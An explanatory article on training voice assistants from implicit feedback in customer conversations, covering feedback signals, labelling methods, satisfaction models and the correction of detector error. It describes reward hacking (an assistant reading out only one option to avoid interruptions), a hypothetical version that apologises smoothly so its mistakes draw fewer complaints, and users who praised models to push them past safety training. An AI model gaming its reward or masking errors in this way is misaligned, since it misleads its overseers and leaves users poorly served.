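# Training a voice assistant on feedback from multi-turn customer conversations

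## How a voice assistant works and what a conversation can teach it

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud or carries them out, for instance by playing a song or booking a table. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are the best-known examples. Amazon and Google have rebuilt theirs around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and call the new versions Alexa+ and Gemini for Home.

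Customers react to a voice assistant by repeating a request in clearer words, talking over a long answer, saying "that's wrong", giving up, or saying thanks. The company's logs record much of this, and engineers can treat these reactions as ratings and train the next version of the assistant on them. This is attractive mostly because it costs less than the usual alternative, paying people to transcribe and label recordings. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2020) argued in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* that such labeling becomes prohibitively expensive as an assistant handles more kinds of request.

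Explicit feedback is a judgement the customer gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback, which is much harder to interpret, is behaviour from which others infer a judgement, such as when the customer interrupts or gives up.

### A table near the Lyric

Suppose a customer asks for "a table for four near the Lyric on Friday". The assistant searches near the wrong place, and the customer says "No, the Lyric theatre". The assistant searches again and starts reading out a long list of restaurants, until the customer interrupts with "the second one". It books that restaurant for seven o'clock. The customer says "make it six thirty", the assistant changes the time, and the customer says "thanks". The next day, the restaurant's system records a cancellation.

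A turn is one utterance by the customer or one response by the assistant. The customer's five turns here seem to contain two complaints, an interruption and a thank-you. To learn from them, an engineer has to know what the software was doing at each point, because the same words can be about different parts of it.

### The chain of components

The device mostly waits for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects one, it streams audio to Amazon's servers until the system determines that the interaction has ended, according to Amazon's FAQ page *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. In the older design that Ponnusamy and colleagues describe, the servers pass the request through separate programs in a fixed order.

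A voice assistant first uses speech recognition to turn sound into text. The recognizer can produce several candidate texts, each with a confidence score. In an example from Amazon (2023), it may transcribe a question about the weather in Menlo Park as "watt is the weather in menlo park", or with "whether" in place of "weather".

Language understanding then turns the text into a form a program can act on. Amazon Science's *Science innovations power Alexa Conversations dialogue management* uses the example "Play 'Rise Up' by Andra Day". The domain, meaning the service that should handle the request, is Music. The intent, meaning what the customer wants done, is PlayMusic. "Rise Up" and "Andra Day" fill the SongName and ArtistName slots. For the restaurant request, the slots would hold a party size, a day and a landmark. Entity resolution then matches the words in a slot to a real thing in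 a catalogue, here one particular Lyric out of possibly several. A dialogue manager keeps track of earlier turns so that the assistant can work out what "the second one" refers to. The assistant then calls the booking service, and speech synthesis reads out the result.

So when the customer says "No, the Lyric theatre", several components are suspects:

- The speech recogniser may have written "lyrics", or lost the word altogether.
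- Language understanding may have labelled "the Lyric" as the name of a restaurant.
- Entity resolution may have picked a different Lyric.
- The search service may have held an old address for the right one.

A request can also fail because the customer was unclear. Ponnusamy and colleagues, who worked with the logs of real Alexa customers, give examples of each problem. Speech recognition turned "play imagine dragons" into "play maj and dragons". Language understanding failed on "don't play this song again skip", although Alexa could handle "thumbs down this song". A customer mistakenly said "play bazzi angel" instead of "play beautiful by bazzi".

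Some failures produce no error message. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026) describes the video search that Amazon built for Alexa+ and identifies misremembered titles as the hardest case. If a customer asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" but wants *Jurassic World Rebirth*, exact matching returns a real but wrong title. A search near the wrong Lyric fails in the same way. In both cases the search completes normally, and the only sign of trouble is what the customer says next.

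### Language models with tools

The older design made customers learn its phrasing. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) describes the formula "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]" and attributes the persistent awkwardness to the limits of pattern matching and intent classification. In an assistant built on a language model, the model receives the conversation so far and descriptions of the services it can call, known as tools. It then writes either a reply or a call to one of those tools. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in February 2025, it listed the restaurant-booking service OpenTable among the tools and said the model could make several calls in sequence, for example to book a lunch and then text a friend about it.

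The model still has to get a series of choices right. The Amazon engineer Luu Tran described them in a talk, of which Kazuya published an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The model first picks an "expert", a piece of software for one kind of task, then one of the expert's functions, then the value of each parameter (for a booking, the place, day, hour and number of guests). Tran thought the first choice was probably the most important and difficult, because a mistake there is very hard to recover from. He also warned that errors compound. As an invented example, if four independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all four succeed only about 81% of the time.

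The same talk describes the risk of fixing an assistant one complaint at a time. As bugs came in, the team added examples of correct calls to the model's instructions, and past a certain point accuracy fell. Examples that helped with the lights made the assistant worse at handling music requests. The engineers eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the functions so that their purpose was obvious. Training on feedback changes the model itself rather than its instructions, but a correction for one kind of request can still make the assistant worse at another.

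A voice assistant also has to respond quickly. Tran reported that the models took orders of magnitude longer to produce output than to read input, so the team could not let them reason at length before acting. A customer who hears nothing for three seconds may well repeat the request, and in a transcript this looks just like a customer repeating a request that the recogniser misheard.

The language model has not replaced all the components around it. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned small models to tag the names in video queries, and these beat a much larger general model by roughly 20% on accuracy. Tags from the small model also agreed across repeated runs and paraphrases 99.5% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the large one. The source of a complaint about Alexa+ may therefore be a small tagging model, the language model that chose the tool, or the tool itself.

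### Models that listen while they speak

In both designs, the assistant and the customer take turns, so the system has to detect when the customer has finished speaking. People pause in the middle of sentences, and Amazon built a new speech recognition engine on large models to handle these pauses. When detection fails, the microphone closes before the customer has finished. Mehta and colleagues mention a request for *Catch Me If You Can* that arrived as "Catch me if you".

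A full-duplex model has no fixed turns. It takes in the customer's audio continuously while producing its own, and at each fraction of a second it outputs either speech or silence. It can stop when the customer interrupts, or keep talking through a cough. Barge-in, where the customer interrupts the assistant, does not require a full-duplex model, since a separate detector can stop the playback. According to Amazon's privacy page, customers with compatible devices can interrupt Alexa in its Follow Up Mode, which is on by default for those who join Alexa+.

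With continuous speech, users can also complain about timing. Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* reports that at the Alexa+ launch, the assistant talked over a presenter who had asked about a document, and it answered correctly only after a second request. A written transcript of that exchange could show the repeated question and the correct answer but not the overlap.

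### Two readings of the same signal

The restaurant conversation offers five reactions to learn from. Each of them supports a good and a bad verdict.

| In the log | The assistant did badly | The assistant did well, or was not the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the Lyric theatre" | It matched "the Lyric" to the wrong place. | The request fitted several places, and the customer supplied the missing detail. |
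| "The second one", spoken over the list | The list was too long to sit through. | The customer heard a good option and took it. |
| "Make it six thirty" | It should have asked for a time before booking. | The customer had no time in mind until the assistant named one. |
| "Thanks" | The customer wanted the conversation to end. | The customer was pleased. |
| Cancellation the next day | The restaurant or the time was wrong. | A guest fell ill, or the restaurant closed for the night. |

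More detail makes some of these cases clear. If the customer interrupted just after the second name, they seem to have been choosing it. If the assistant had already reached the ninth name, the last seven probably wasted the customer's time. An engineer can tell these two cases apart only if the log records timings as well as words.

The cancellation is hard to use as feedback because it comes so late. Before looking for feedback, engineers cut a log into sessions, which are runs of turns on one device with no gap longer than a set limit. Ponnusamy and colleagues set the limit at 45 seconds, so the cancellation would fall outside the booking's session. They also counted a session as a success unless it ended in a sign of failure, such as the customer saying "stop" or walking away after Alexa could not find something. By that rule the restaurant session is a success, but judged by what became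 of the booking, it is a failure. The assistant would therefore learn opposite lessons from the same five customer turns, depending on which score was used. Neither score shows which turn deserves the credit or the blame, a problem called credit assignment.

### From logs to a new version

Most training terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives a reward for good results. The *policy* is the model that chooses what the assistant says or does next. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the conversation so far, and training changes those probabilities.

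A *preference pair* is two responses to the same context, with a label showing which is better. When a customer asks for "a table for four near the Lyric on Friday", the assistant might search near the wrong place, or it might ask "Do you mean the Lyric theatre?" If someone labels the question as better, the two responses become a preference pair. The log contains only the response the assistant gave, so much of the work is finding a fair second response to compare it with.

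A *reward model* takes a conversation and a response and produces a number, which should be high when customers or judges would approve of the response. It can score the many responses that no person has looked at. *Preference optimisation* then trains the policy to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Some methods train a reward model first and push the policy towards high scores, while others adjust the policy directly from the pairs. Engineers usually keep the new policy close to the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this round of training, because a policy that strays too far tends to score well in unintended ways, which is called reward hacking. For example, an assistant that loses points for every interruption could learn to read out a single restaurant and stop, which would prevent interruptions but leave customers without a choice.

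In practice the work runs in a loop:

1. The company logs each turn, ideally with the recogniser's text, the services that the assistant called and the timing of the speech.
2. Paid reviewers, fixed rules or another language model acting as a judge label turns or whole conversations as good or bad.
3. Engineers build preference pairs from the labels, or train a reward model on them.
4. They train the policy.
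5. They check the new policy on stored conversations and then run an A/B test, which assigns customers at random to the old or the new version. If the results hold up, they release it.

The new version then produces logs that will differ from the old ones. Mehta and colleagues report that complex requests such as "movies for date-night?" rose from under 1% of traffic on Fire TV, Amazon's television platform, to nearly 6% over two years, as customers learned what the assistant could now answer. Labels from earlier conversations therefore under-represent the requests that a better assistant attracts.

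### What companies disclose

Amazon has confirmed the general methods behind Alexa+ but has published very little about how they use customers' conversations. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview from June, the company's vice president for Alexa and Echo said that over 70 models are behind the assistant and that Amazon's own models handle most of the traffic. He said that Amazon trains the models differently for different tasks, and that the result depends on the right data, the right post-training (the training that comes after a model first learns from large amounts of text) and "doing the right reinforcement learning". He did not say what that reinforcement learning rewards or whether it uses customers' reactions.

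Rausch did name a measure of success for one feature, the personality styles in Alexa+. He said over 90% of customers stay with the style they pick. That figure is also ambiguous, since people keep settings they have forgotten about as well as ones they like. Customer feedback can also lead to new options. Chain Store Age reports that Amazon made the "Brief" style because customers had asked for shorter answers.

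According to its Alexa privacy page, Amazon uses customers' interactions with Alexa to train its machine learning models, and people review an "extremely small sample" of them. A reviewer might notice that Alexa mistook "Austin" for "Boston" in a weather request, or might judge whether an answer about a current event was accurate and appropriate. These labels describe real spoken conversations, but they come from reviewers rather than customers. The British version of the page lists speech recognition and language understanding as the systems that learn from requests. In 2023 a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Amazon used only an "extremely small fraction" of voice recordings to train Alexa, but didn't give a figure.

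Customers can limit some of this by deleting recordings and transcripts and by managing how Amazon uses their voice recordings to improve its services. If a customer chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps text transcripts for 30 days, partly to improve its services. If a customer clicks a thumbs-down, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text even after the customer deletes the conversation. Amazon may also continue to use systems it trained on data it has since deleted. WashU reports that owners of three Echo models can no longer have the device process their commands locally, and that all commands now go to Amazon's cloud.

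Two other documents are relevant to preference training. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists "preference ranking" among its ways of curating training data and mentions user feedback as an input to evaluation, but it covers all of the company's generative AI services and does not connect either practice to Alexa conversations. Amazon also advertised for someone to work on RLHF and DPO "for production deployment" in the group behind Alexa+, according to a copy of the advertisement on a job board. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) typically trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the policy against it, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model. The advertisement is weak evidence of how Alexa+ is trained, because it shows what skills the team wants but not which methods are used in the product or whose preferences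 the models learn.

Google's disclosures are similar. According to *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google uses a customer's activity to improve its services, "including training generative AI models", whenever the Home History setting is on, and it keeps that activity for 18 months by default. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes a more private method, federated learning, which trains on data that stays on the customer's device. Google uses it only for customers who turn it on, and only to train the technology that detects when someone is addressing the assistant.

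None of these statements explains how a correction such as "No, the Lyric theatre" changes a model. The detailed accounts come from research papers, many of them about text chatbots or earlier versions of Alexa.

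## Finding feedback in conversation logs

Before training on a raw log, engineers have to decide where each conversation begins and ends, find the customer turns that contain a judgement, and label the response each judgement is about.

### Cutting the log into sessions

The time limit that separates sessions can easily be too short or too long. Suppose the assistant books the table for seven o'clock, and the customer spends 70 seconds asking a friend whether that suits her before saying "Make it six thirty". The 45-second limit that Ponnusamy and colleagues used would put the correction in a new session without the booking, and the old session would end with a completed booking and no complaint. A five-minute limit would keep the two turns together. But if a child asked the same speaker for a cartoon two minutes after the customer's "thanks", the longer limit would add that request to the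 booking session, because a session belongs to a device and several people may share it.

The gap between a customer's two utterances includes the time the assistant spends speaking. If the assistant reads out restaurants for 50 seconds, the gap exceeds 45 seconds even though nobody has been silent. Counting from the end of the assistant's speech avoids this.

Engineers can choose a limit by splitting the same log at several values, such as 30, 60, 120 and 300 seconds, and having reviewers check a sample of the turns that each longer limit adds to a conversation. The limit is too long once most of those turns concern unrelated requests. No single limit suits every signal, because customers tend to rephrase within seconds but may let a song play for three minutes before rejecting it. For songs and bookings, engineers can link events by the song or booking, so that they can still connect a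 next-day cancellation to the conversation that caused it.

### The signals in a log

The table compares the main signals. The frequencies are rough judgements, since published studies count different signals in different logs.

| Signal | How common | How clear | How delayed | Only in speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction | Rare | Clear verdict, usually without a reason | Seconds to minutes | No |
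| "Stop" | Common | Unclear: it cuts off bad answers, and also songs the customer has finished with | None | No, many chatbots have a stop button |
| Barge-in | Common on devices that allow it | Unclear without the exact timing | None | Yes |
| Rephrase | Common | Fairly clear if it comes quickly and repeats most of the words | One turn | No, but only speech adds a slower or louder voice |
| Correction | Common in long conversations | Clear, and often contains the fix | One turn | No |
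| Request for clarification | Occasional | Unclear: the answer left something out, or the customer became curious | One turn | No, but a spoken "what?" may only mean the customer didn't hear |
| Abandonment | Common | Very unclear, since customers also fall silent after a success | Until the session limit runs out | No |
| Song playback time | Very common for music | Clear only when very short or very long | Seconds to minutes | No |
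| Task completion | Common for bookings, timers and lights | Clear that the service ran, less clear that it did the right thing | Seconds | No |
| Later cancellation | Rare | Unclear | Hours or days | No |
| Return the next day | Common | Very unclear: habit, satisfaction or an unsolved problem | A day | No |

Explicit ratings are among the clearest signals, but they are often scarce. Customers of voice services tend not to rate what they hear, according to Amazon Science's *How Alexa can use song-playback duration to learn customers’ preferences* (2018), so Amazon's researchers tried using playback time as a rating. They scored a song −1 if it played for less than 30 seconds and +1 if it played for longer.

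A customer may stop a favourite song to answer the door, or leave the room while the wrong song plays on. The researchers therefore gave more weight to playbacks far from the 30-second threshold. A convex quadratic, which rises slowly near the threshold and steeply at the extremes, worked best of the weighting functions they tried. As an invented example, suppose a song that stops after d seconds gets a weight of ((30 − d)/30)². A song that stops after one second then gets 0.93, and one that stops after 25 seconds gets 0.03. A straight line would give the second song 0.17, which is a lot for such doubtful evidence.

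The researchers had no customer ratings to check the scores against, so they tested whether the scores correlated with playback times on other dates. The test shows that customers' listening is predictable, but not how often a long playback means that the customer liked the song.

### Rules on the next turn

The cheapest way to label a response is to apply a fixed rule to whatever the customer says next. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe such a rule for a text assistant that learns which of a person's stored preferences to use. It has three steps:

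1. Look for keywords. Negative ones such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and positive ones such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1.
2. Compare the person's last two turns. The software converts each turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of the two. This is near 1 for texts with much the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. Below 0.2, the person has probably changed the subject, so the rule shrinks the reward.
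3. Clip the result to between −1 and 1.

The rule needs no extra language model call, so it can run on every turn. To test how much the rule's details mattered, Hao and colleagues replayed their logs with altered rules and compared what the assistant learned about each person. Removing half of the negative keywords made no difference. Adding noisy keywords roughly doubled the size of the learned preferences and pointed them in a mostly different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.18 to the originals.

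The first result is only weakly reassuring. Removing the keywords left the outcome identical to three decimal places, probably because they almost never occurred in the logs. A language model also played the user in those logs, which covered maths and coding tasks, and real customers may complain in more varied words.

The same study adjusts the reward to avoid blaming the wrong component. If the reward is strongly negative and the assistant had found no relevant preference in its memory, 90% of the reward counts against the memory search. If it had found one, only 20% does, because the fault then probably lies in the written reply. When the researchers removed this adjustment, the learned preferences grew to more than five times their usual size. A voice assistant has more components that can fail, and engineers could use the speech recogniser's confidence score in a similar way.

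*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used even simpler rules. Its data came from real people's typed conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, and contained 3.1 million of the chatbot's replies. One rule marks a reply as good if the person answered it. Another requires the answer to have at least 5 words, or 20 in a stricter version. A third also requires the answer to sound positive or joyful. Pang and colleagues warn that a long answer may be a tirade against the chatbot.

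These rules make some sense for small talk but work poorly for a voice assistant. All four of the customer's reactions in the restaurant conversation are shorter than five words, so the length rule would mark every response as bad, including the one the customer answered with "thanks". The first rule has a similar problem, because a customer whose lights have just come on has no reason to say anything more.

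Detecting rephrases requires a different rule, based on how many words two requests share. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both requests divided by the number that appear in either. If the customer had repeated the whole request as "a table for four near the Lyric theatre on Friday", the two versions would share nine of ten words, for a score of 0.9. The actual reply, "No, the Lyric theatre", shares only "the" and "Lyric" out of eleven, for a score of 0.18. A rule that flags high overlap would catch the rephrase but miss the correction. It would also wrongly flag a customer who says "volume up" twice, most likely because they want the music louder still.

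### Sorting turns with a language model

A language model can use the whole conversation to decide what a turn means. The scheme that several studies use comes from Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend. It has one positive category, for turns such as "great job", and four negative ones:

- *Repeat or rephrase*: the customer makes the same request again in other words.
- *Make aware with correction*: the customer points out the mistake and supplies the fix, as in "No, the Lyric theatre".
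- *Make aware without correction*: the customer says only that something is wrong.
- *Ask for clarification*: the customer asks for something the answer should have included, such as the restaurant's address.

Everything else counts as no feedback, including new requests and ordinary next steps.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the scheme to label every human turn after the first in 109 real text conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. People in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly testing and comparing models, while WildChat users had free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

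Two annotators independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a turn contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for the three-way choice between positive, negative and none, and 0.60 for the full set of categories. So even careful readers who can see the whole conversation often disagree about the kind of complaint.

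More than half of the human turns late in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The share is probably lower in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set in which every conversation contained some feedback, and people who get the right answer the first time often leave without replying. A voice assistant that mostly sets timers would have far fewer turns with feedback.

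Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to find the feedback. Of the turns it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of all the feedback turns (its recall). In a log with 1,000 feedback turns, a detector like this would find 359 and wrongly flag about 229 other turns. An earlier prompt for the same model had a precision of 76.0% but a recall of only 27.0%. Recall reached 69.2% on short excerpts that ended in a feedback turn, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in picking feedback out of a long conversation.

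Praise can be a misleading training signal even when it is detected correctly. Liu and colleagues scored thousands of human messages for toxicity and found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When they read examples, they saw people praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, some people trying to get around the model's safety training used praise to encourage it to continue. This doesn't hold for all praise. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average. On a shared speaker, a child who gets an explicit song despite a parent's filter might say thanks, and the log would then contain praise for a response that the filter should have blocked.

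Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. Fewer than 3% of the sampled responses were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether the person's reaction was positive, negative or neither.

Newer models probably detect feedback better than GPT-4o-mini, but direct measurements are scarce. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used the newer Qwen3-30B to sort real text conversations into the same categories. It then used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference, and the original recipe may have been fine for others. Gemini classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as applying to everyone. A human annotator reviewed 165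 of Gemini's classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. The paper's list of stages checked by hand includes this filter but not Qwen's detection of the feedback, so the accuracy of that first step remains uncertain.

In the restaurant conversation, the filter would probably keep "No, the Lyric theatre", because other people in the same town may mean the same theatre. It should drop "make it six thirty", which applies only to one customer's plans.

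Models also have trouble detecting when customers contradict themselves. For example, a customer might ask for a vegetarian restaurant and a few turns later say "book the steakhouse". *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested language models by having them classify each turn as an unstated conflict with an earlier request, an open change of mind or normal dialogue. The models frequently classified the unstated conflicts as normal dialogue. If the customer later complains about the steakhouse, a labelling model that missed the contradiction is likely to attribute the complaint to a simple mistake by the assistant.

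### Models that predict satisfaction

Rules and language models label a response based on the customer's words. Another approach is to collect ratings for some conversations and train a model to predict the ratings of the rest. Amazon's best-documented attempt at this is an Alexa model described in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020). The model builds on *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), which covered 14 domains and used ratings from novice and experienced Alexa users.

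The 2020 data consisted of 3,129 spoken conversations with 20,167 turns, across 28 domains that included music, weather and restaurant booking. Study participants rated each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Trained annotators separately rated each exchange (one request and its response) on a five-point scale. Amazon Science's *Automatically assessing conversations with Alexa* explains that the researchers wanted both kinds of rating because people often disagree about a conversation as a whole but agree more about single turns.

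The model describes each exchange with 17 features. Two are embeddings of the customer's words and of Alexa's reply. Others include the recogniser's confidence, whether the customer interrupted Alexa, the similarity between this request and the next, and the seconds between them. Because some features depend on the next request, the label for a response is only complete one turn later, which is not a problem for stored logs.

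A bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, processes the exchanges both from first to last and from last to first. It predicts a rating for each one. An attention layer then gives each predicted rating a weight, and the model combines the weighted ratings with its summary of the whole conversation to predict the customer's overall rating. Training minimises the errors on both kinds of rating at once:

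$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}L_t + \frac{1}{2\sigma_d^2}L_d + \log\sigma_t + \log\sigma_d$$

Here $L_t$ is the mean squared error on the annotators' turn ratings, and $L_d$ is the same error on the customers' overall ratings. The model learns $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$, which represent how noisy each kind of rating is. The noisier kind gets less weight. The logarithms keep the model from reducing its loss by treating all the ratings as noise. In the trained model, $\sigma_d^2$ was 1.2 times $\sigma_t^2$, so an error on a customer's rating counted about 83% as much as an equal error on an annotator's.

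Amazon Science reports that the model was 27% more accurate than an earlier neural network, meaning that the correlation between predicted and actual customer ratings rose from 0.43 to 0.70. The comparison favored the new model because the earlier network did not have the embeddings. A similar network with embeddings but without the joint training reached 0.66, and the margin of error on both scores was about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from giving the model the words of the conversation.

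The attention layer was meant to give more weight to the failures that matter more. In one published example, a customer spends twelve turns trying to find out about the film *Hustlers* and where to see it. With equal weights, each turn would count for 0.083. The learned weights range from 0.073 to 0.090, with the failed turns slightly higher. The prediction is therefore still close to a plain average, and the weights assign credit to individual turns only crudely.

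In another example, a customer tries and fails to book a restaurant. The assistant says it cannot handle the first request, then asks for a time and a date, and finally reports that it has found no matching restaurant. The customer says "Ok" and then "Stop". The model predicted an overall rating of 2.3, but the customer gave a 4. The model also gave very low ratings to the last two exchanges, where annotators saw little wrong. Bodigutla and colleagues attribute the error in the overall rating to a generous customer and acknowledge that their model does not account for such differences between customers.

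Supporting a new kind of request took little extra data. When the researchers added a domain for film recommendations and tickets, the model needed only a tenth of the domain's conversations to separate satisfactory turns from unsatisfactory ones about as well as it could with nearly all of them. Predicting how satisfied people were took about 60%. In the same domain, turns with misunderstood theatre names tended to be rated 1, the lowest rating, and turns with misunderstood choices such as "pick the fourth one" tended to be rated 2. Customers might judge these mistakes similarly.

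In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers while they read text chatbot answers to 1,336 questions. With these signals, a reward model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. A voice assistant without a screen or camera can't record either signal, so the nearest equivalents are the timing of the user's speech and their tone of voice.

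### The restaurant conversation, labelled three ways

Each row of the table shows one of the assistant's responses and what the customer said next. The opening request has no label because there was no earlier response to rate. The ratings in the last column are guesses based on the patterns in the Alexa study.

| Response | What the customer said next | Keyword rule | Language model | Satisfaction model (1 to 5) |
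|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches near the wrong place | "No, the Lyric theatre" | 0, or −1 if "no" is on the list | Negative: make aware with correction | About 1.5 |
| Reads out a long list | "The second one", as an interruption | 0 | No feedback | About 3 |
| Books a table for seven o'clock | "Make it six thirty" | 0 | No feedback, or make aware with correction | About 3.5 |
| Changes the booking | "Thanks" | Up to +1 | Positive | About 5 |
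| Says nothing more | Nothing | No label | No label | About 4 |

The keyword rule does worst on the one obvious mistake. Adding "no" to the keyword list would catch it, but the rule would then also penalise the assistant when a customer says "no, that's all". The rule may also discount the "thanks", because it treats low similarity as a sign of a change of subject, and a bare thank-you has little in common with "make it six thirty".

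In a transcript, "the second one" looks like an ordinary choice from the long list, so the language model is unlikely to label it as feedback. The Alexa model would detect that the customer interrupted and that the response was long, but none of its 17 features records which restaurant the assistant was reading out at the time. It would therefore give the same rating whether the customer interrupted after the second name or the ninth.

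Human annotators could also disagree about the time change, so their guidelines need a rule for such cases. For example, a change could count as a correction only if the assistant acted on a detail the customer had not given.

None of the three methods uses the next day's cancellation. To use it, engineers would have to match the restaurant's record to the session by booking number, then decide which of the assistant's responses, if any, to mark down.

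## Measuring and correcting the noise in implicit feedback

Engineers who infer labels from customers' behaviour run into four kinds of error, and each needs its own test.

| Error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random mislabelling | The detector misses some complaints and flags some harmless turns, at the same rate whatever the assistant did. | Have people label a random sample of turns, then compare the detector's error rates across kinds of request. They should be about equal. |
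| Wrong turn or component | The label blames speech recognition for "No, the Lyric theatre", but the search service had an old address. | Correct the suspected component's output by hand, rerun the request and see whether the result improves. |
| Silence | A customer gives up on the assistant and phones the restaurant. | Check a random sample of the sessions in which nobody complained. |
| Error that depends on the assistant's behaviour | A new version apologises so well that fewer customers complain about the same mistakes. | Measure the detector's error rates separately for each version. |

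Random mislabelling shrinks the measured difference between two versions of the assistant, but with enough data the better version still scores higher. The other errors can make the worse version score higher, and collecting more data then only increases confidence in the wrong result.

### What a detector's mistakes do to the defect rate

Suppose the assistant gets 5% of turns wrong, and a detector catches 80% of these defects (its catch rate) but wrongly flags 10% of good turns (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 turns, it flags 40 of the 50 defects and 95 of the 950 good turns. It therefore flags 13.5% of all turns, and only about 30% of the flagged turns are defects.

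If engineers then fix a fifth of the defects, 4% of turns go wrong. Out of 1,000 turns, the detector now flags 32 defects and 96 good turns, or 12.8%. The 20% drop in defects lowers the flagged rate by only about 5%.

Engineers can recover the true rate if they know how often the detector errs. Let $\theta$ be the true defect rate, $c$ the catch rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the flagged rate. Flags come from defects and from good turns:

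$$p = c\,\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (c-f)\,\theta$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{c-f}$$

For the two versions above, this gives (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 5% and (12.8 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI judges, provided the judge does better than random guessing. In practice nobody knows $c$ and $f$ exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from human-labelled examples.

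### When a new version changes the error rates

Suppose the next version makes as many mistakes as the original but sounds more confident and apologises more warmly. Fewer customers object, so the catch rate falls to 60%. The detector now flags 30 defects and 95 good turns, or 12.5% of turns. This is lower than the 12.8% that followed a real cut in defects, so judged by flags alone, this version looks better than the one engineers fixed.

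The correction increases the error if engineers keep using the old rates. It then gives (12.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 3.6%, an apparent drop of more than a quarter. With the new catch rate, it gives (12.5 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 5%, which is correct.

If the real rates have moved to $c'$ and $f'$ while engineers still use $c$ and $f$, the estimate is off by:

$$\frac{(c'-c)\,\theta + (f'-f)(1-\theta)}{c-f}$$

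In this example, the 20-point fall in the catch rate lowers the estimate by 1.4 percentage points. A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate, from 10% to 11%, would raise it by almost as much, because good turns outnumber defects 19 to 1. A version that reads out longer lists could easily cause a rise of that size, because it would get more harmless interruptions.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this with text models and AI judges. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from a standard benchmark, but the raw verdicts of two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, those gaps grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

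The judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen 2.5's. For one judge, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but dividing by 0.09 made the estimate almost useless, with an error range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Checking whether the judges' error rates differ between models can warn that a shared correction is unreliable, but finding no clear difference is little evidence that it is reliable. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges assessed them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind.

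Correction can't work if the detector flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's text agent for ordering food and drink, using generated test conversations. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The AI judge that scored the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of the 220 conversations in one set. These notes had no effect because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

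The judge's catch rate was also highest for mistakes visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and lowest for those that depend on several turns. In one multi-turn test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy when the order is already in the cart and then asks the agent to confirm the order. A catch rate averaged over all mistakes hides this difference. If a new version of an assistant makes fewer language mistakes and more cart mistakes, the average catch rate will fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

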